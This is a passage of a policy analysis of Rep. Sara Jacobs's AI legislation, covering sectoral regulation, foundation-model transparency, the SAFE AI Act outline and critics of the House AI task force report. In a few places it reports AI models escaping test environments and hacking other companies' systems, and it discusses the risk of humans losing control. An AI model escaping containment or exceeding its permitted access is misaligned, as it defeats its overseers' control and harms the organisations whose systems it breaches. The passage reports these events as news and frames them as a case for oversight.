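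A member can win a provision in a bill and still vote against the bill. The committee settles amendments before it votes on the whole bill, and an amendment stays in even if its sponsor then votes no. A member can improve a bill that will probably pass anyway and still think it does more harm than good.

One fair complaint is that if enough members had voted as Jacobs did, the provisions her office celebrates would have failed along with the bills. She could rely on others to pass the bills, at least when the margins were wide. But the House passed the FY2027 bill by only four votes, so two members switching sides would have defeated it, along with her AI provisions.

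If members had to support any bill containing their amendments, a committee chairman could win their votes with small concessions. Voting against the FY2026 bill also did not stop Jacobs from getting AI provisions into the next one.

### The FY2027 provision on nuclear launch

One of those provisions concerns nuclear launch. According to Jacobs's office, the House's FY2027 bill would require the Pentagon to update its policies on AI and the use of force, and to "adhere to existing law requiring human involvement in the nuclear launch process" when it does.

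The office doesn't name the existing law. Section 1638 is the most likely candidate, but "requiring" is a strong word for a section that only sets out what AI "should not" do. If the office does mean Section 1638, the new provision would require the Pentagon to follow a statement of policy.

The FY2027 provision would still add something, because it would give the officials who write the new guidance a specific duty, and Congress could check their work against it. Section 1638 doesn't assign anyone a task. The timing is also useful because the Pentagon is already under orders to rewrite Directive 3000.09. But even if the provision survives negotiations with the Senate, it would not cut off money for a system that weakened human control, which Lieu and Markey proposed doing in 2023.

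## What did Jacobs say of the rest of the report, and what did critics find missing?

Jacobs praised the report as a whole and hoped it would be "a starting point". Besides nuclear launch, she also highlighted its support for sectoral regulators and international collaboration. The report does support both, but it recommends less than she wanted.

Critics' most serious complaint was that the report neglected catastrophic risks, such as AI systems escaping human control. As of early December 2026, Jacobs has an outline of a plan for dealing with those risks, but not yet a bill.

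### Her overall verdict

At the press conference on December 17, 2024, Jacobs said she had run for Congress partly because it had failed to keep up with challenges like new technology, according to her office. She thought AI could help with poverty and access to health care but also carried big risks. She was "so proud" of the report and did not criticize it beyond adding that "we have a long way to go".

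She also hoped the report would show that the two parties can find "common ground" on a subject as complicated as AI, despite the election six weeks earlier. That was reasonable, since an evenly split group had agreed on the report. But it's easier to agree on advice than on law, and the members put off some of the hardest questions. On whether federal law should override state AI laws, for example, they described several options and recommended a study, as Kudrin and colleagues note.

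### Sectoral regulators

The report's civil rights chapter recommends giving sectoral regulators the "tools and expertise" to handle AI risks in their fields, so Congress would not need to create one regulator for all AI.

The legislation Jacobs said this "mirrors" is the Sectoral AI Governance Act, H.R. 9125. She introduced it on June 3, 2026, 17 months into a 24-month Congress.

H.R. 9125 only partly "mirrors" the recommendation, which is mainly about capacity, meaning whether an agency has the people and technical knowledge to deal with AI. The bill is mainly about legal power, and it goes further than the report there because it would let agencies write new rules. It does less on capacity because it provides no money or staff, although agencies that write rules under it would have to tell Congress what extra staff and resources they need.

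### How H.R. 9125 would work

Under the *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an agency that enforces a federal law could use the new power if its head determines, from the available evidence, that an "algorithmic decision-making system" will probably "materially contribute" to violations of that law. The agency could then write rules to reduce those violations. The Act also defines the main terms.

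An algorithmic decision-making system is software that makes a decision, or helps a person make one in a way that can change the outcome. This covers ordinary statistical software as well as AI, but not passive infrastructure such as web hosting. To "materially contribute" is to play a significant role in causing or enabling a violation. Minor support unrelated to the violation doesn't count.

Suppose a company sells landlords software that scores rental applicants. The software marks down people from mostly Black or Hispanic zip codes, even when their income and credit are the same as those of people it approves. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bill to Hold AI Accountable* (2026), her staff use this example and point out that it could violate the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces that law, so under the bill it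 could respond like this:

1. HUD publishes an early notice at least 60 days before it proposes a rule. The notice describes the software and the part of the law at stake, and asks the public whether the software is likely to contribute to violations.
2. HUD consults the White House's regulatory office about possible conflicts with other agencies' rules, and the government's technical experts about how the software works.
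3. HUD determines that violations are likely and proposes a rule, such as requiring tests for discriminatory patterns before landlords use the software. It considers public comments and issues the final rule.
4. If a landlord uses untested software anyway, HUD can treat this as a violation of the Fair Housing Act.
5. Within three years, HUD reviews the rule, and it must amend or repeal the rule if it no longer fits.

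HUD could penalize the landlord for skipping the test even if it hadn't proved that the software kept a particular family from getting an apartment. Under the bill, only HUD could enforce the testing rule, but rejected applicants could still sue for discrimination under the Fair Housing Act.

H.R. 9125 would probably change hiring more than housing. The Fair Housing Act already lets HUD write rules, so the bill would mostly remove doubt about whether those rules can cover algorithms. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, lets the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issue only procedural regulations. Because the commission can sue employers, it counts as an enforcing agency under the bill, and it could write binding rules for software that sorts job applications if the software seemed likely to screen out women illegally. The task force never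 specifically recommended such rules.

### Where the bill is weak

The bill permits agencies to write rules but does not require them to, so Ruth Whittaker of the think tank Third Way overstated it when she praised it for "directing every agency to provide clear guidance". An agency that finds a likely problem and writes no rule would have to explain why in a public report every two years, but this would not apply to an agency that never looks for problems.

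The bill also depends on existing law. If the rental software marked people down for using an old phone, and this had no connection to race or any other trait the law protects, HUD would have no violation to prevent. This kind of unfairness could happen. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, warned when the report came out that AI systems can develop "unexpected, and even arbitrary, preferences".

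The bill's prospects in this Congress are poor. LegiScan's *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (2026) lists two Democratic sponsors and no Republicans, and shows that the House sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee and the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. If the bill hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and a member will have to reintroduce it.

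The lack of a Republican sponsor is a little surprising, because Obernolte also wants sector-by-sector oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Bipartisan Sector by Sector AI Regulation Is the Way Forward*. The parties can evidently agree that existing agencies should handle AI but still disagree on whether to give them more power.

### How far should the safeguards go?

Business groups liked the sectoral approach. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Jordan Crenshaw said that the report closely matched the Chamber's own call for "sector-specific, risk-based" governance. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses. In one, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, was pleased that the report didn't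 call for "sweeping mandates".

Civil rights groups were glad that the report acknowledged discrimination by AI systems, but wanted firmer requirements. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for regular testing and a ban on biased AI. Access Now, a digital rights group, suggested that companies assess an algorithm's likely effects before using it. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute was harsher and found "few meaningful policy recommendations" to address the harms the report described.

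The task force had heard these arguments. Wiley said that its members consulted her and several of her organization's advisers. They seem to have accepted much of what the groups told them about the problem but recommended less than the groups wanted.

Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, objected more fundamentally to the sectoral approach. Its head of technology policy, Amina Fazlullah, argued that the report would have regulators act only after harm occurred, and that Congress should instead require companies to build in safety from the start. H.R. 9125 would partly address this, since HUD could require testing before anyone uses the rental software. But the bill would not itself set any safety requirement, so Fazlullah's objection still applies wherever an agency doesn't act. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Public Citizen, a consumer group, both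 welcomed the bill.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about state law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, complained that the report "completely punts" on the growing number of state AI rules, which he feared would hold back American companies. The ACLU said in a statement that states should keep their authority to build on federal protections.

Jacobs has sided with the ACLU. H.R. 9125 would leave state rules in place unless they conflicted with the bill or with a federal rule made under it. Obernolte has gone further toward what businesses want. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, and critics objected that its single federal standard would override state action. One opponent, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the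 Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A floor is a minimum that states can exceed, while a ceiling stops them from going further. Thierer has a point, because a small company that sells software nationwide may struggle to follow dozens of different laws. But a ceiling is good for the public only if the federal rules are strong, and the report did not recommend rules strong enough to replace what the states were doing.

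### Global governance

Jacobs also said she was pleased that the report encourages US engagement in international standards and "further international collaboration". Her reason was that global AI governance has to include governments and civil society groups from the Global South, so that no one is exploited or overlooked.

The report recommends continued US involvement in standards and work with "like-minded allies", but not what Jacobs described. It gives no particular role to poorer countries or civil society groups. Kudrin and colleagues summarize the aim as "maintaining U.S. leadership in global AI norms", which is a different goal from sharing control.

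Nothing in the report rules out the approach Jacobs wants, since the United States could treat Kenya or Ghana as a like-minded ally. Technical standards would cover only part of that approach, though. A standard might specify how to test a chatbot for errors in Swahili, but it wouldn't give Swahili speakers a say in where companies use the chatbot or who profits from it.

Jacobs had raised the issue of the Global South when she joined the task force, so the report fell short of one of her aims on this point. Neither H.R. 9125 nor the transparency bill she helped introduce in 2026 deals with the Global South.

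### Catastrophic risk

The strongest criticism came from the Center for AI Policy. In its *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the report a "critical step forward", but the center had "serious reservations" about the neglect of catastrophic risks. It pointed out that the word "catastrophic" appears only once in 273 pages, in a footnote.

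The center objected that the report seemed to assume AI would never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states in building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also objected that the report didn't discuss the danger of humans losing control of advanced AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The center wanted Congress to create a new agency to regulate the most advanced AI.

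Counting how often a word appears is a crude test, but people with the opposite view read the report the same way. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, praised it for rejecting "alarmist" scenarios of AI doom and for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative risks. The ACLU also welcomed its focus on "real, not speculative, harms".

There was a decent case for this in 2024. Discriminatory software was already hurting people, and Congress could easily have written bad rules for dangers nobody had seen. But nobody can demonstrate a loss of control of AI until one has happened, and by then it may be too late to write the rules.

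Later events have supported the center's criticism. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped. Days later, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action.

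The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan have introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI. Both leaders of the task force have proposed much more specific rules for these companies than their report did.

### The transparency bill

On March 26, 2026, Jacobs joined Don Beyer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, in introducing the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The bill would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to decide what companies must disclose about these models, either to the public or only to the commission.

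The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) covers a company that offers a foundation model if the model meets any of these tests:

- it performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to, for example, security or public health;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
- its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

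Companies would have to summarize where their training data came from, describe the risks they foresee, and explain how they monitor and respond to incidents. They would also have to report how their models perform in tests and what precautions apply when the models are asked risky questions, including those about cybersecurity and about biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The bill therefore partly addresses the center's concern about weapons, since outsiders could see which companies test for the danger. In *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called transparency "the first step toward detecting and addressing potential harms." But the bill would still let a company disclose that its model gives dangerous answers and then release it anyway.

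The bill would do even less about loss of control. It has no requirement aimed at that danger, though the FTC could perhaps treat it as a risk companies should foresee. The disclosures apply to models a company provides to others, so the bill might not cover a model that escapes during internal testing. It also exempts fully open-source models, even though users can often remove their safeguards.

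The disclosures might be more useful to artists and writers. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty called the report's section on intellectual property "a giant letdown", partly because it left disputes over training data to the courts. A summary of data sources under H.R. 8094 could help people find out whether a company had used their work, though the bill wouldn't settle who owes whom money. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed the bill.

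AI companies also want a federal transparency rule, mainly to avoid having to follow different requirements in each state, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. H.R. 8094 would not guarantee them a single set of requirements, because it has no clause overriding state laws.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

Jacobs responded most directly to the center's criticism on November 19, 2026, when she, Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Jacobs complained that AI companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

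The act would require frontier developers to report incidents and to have safety frameworks, which are plans for managing the dangers of their models. Maloy said it would also bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

H.R. 8094 lacks that last power. With it, the government could do more than read the company's account if a model escaped during testing. The outline also takes Jacobs's usual position on state law; she called it "a floor – not a ceiling".

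The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text in late November. They released the outline about six weeks before the end of this Congress, so any serious attempt to pass it will almost certainly wait until the next Congress.

### Jobs and the economy

In April 2026, Jacobs and Obernolte introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act, H.R. 8345, the House version of a bill by Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. The bill would create a commission from both parties and both chambers to study how AI is changing the economy.

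The task force's report predicted that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, would augment most jobs rather than replace them, according to Kudrin and colleagues. Jacobs sounded less sure in her office's *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026). She said she was constantly hearing from young people who were "absolutely terrified" that AI would take their jobs, and she wanted to find out whether they were right.

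The commission would publish its projections within seven months and, within 13, its final recommendations on subjects including retraining, taxes and unemployment insurance. Like the task force, it could only advise Congress. LegiScan's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to five committees. This bill will also expire in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.
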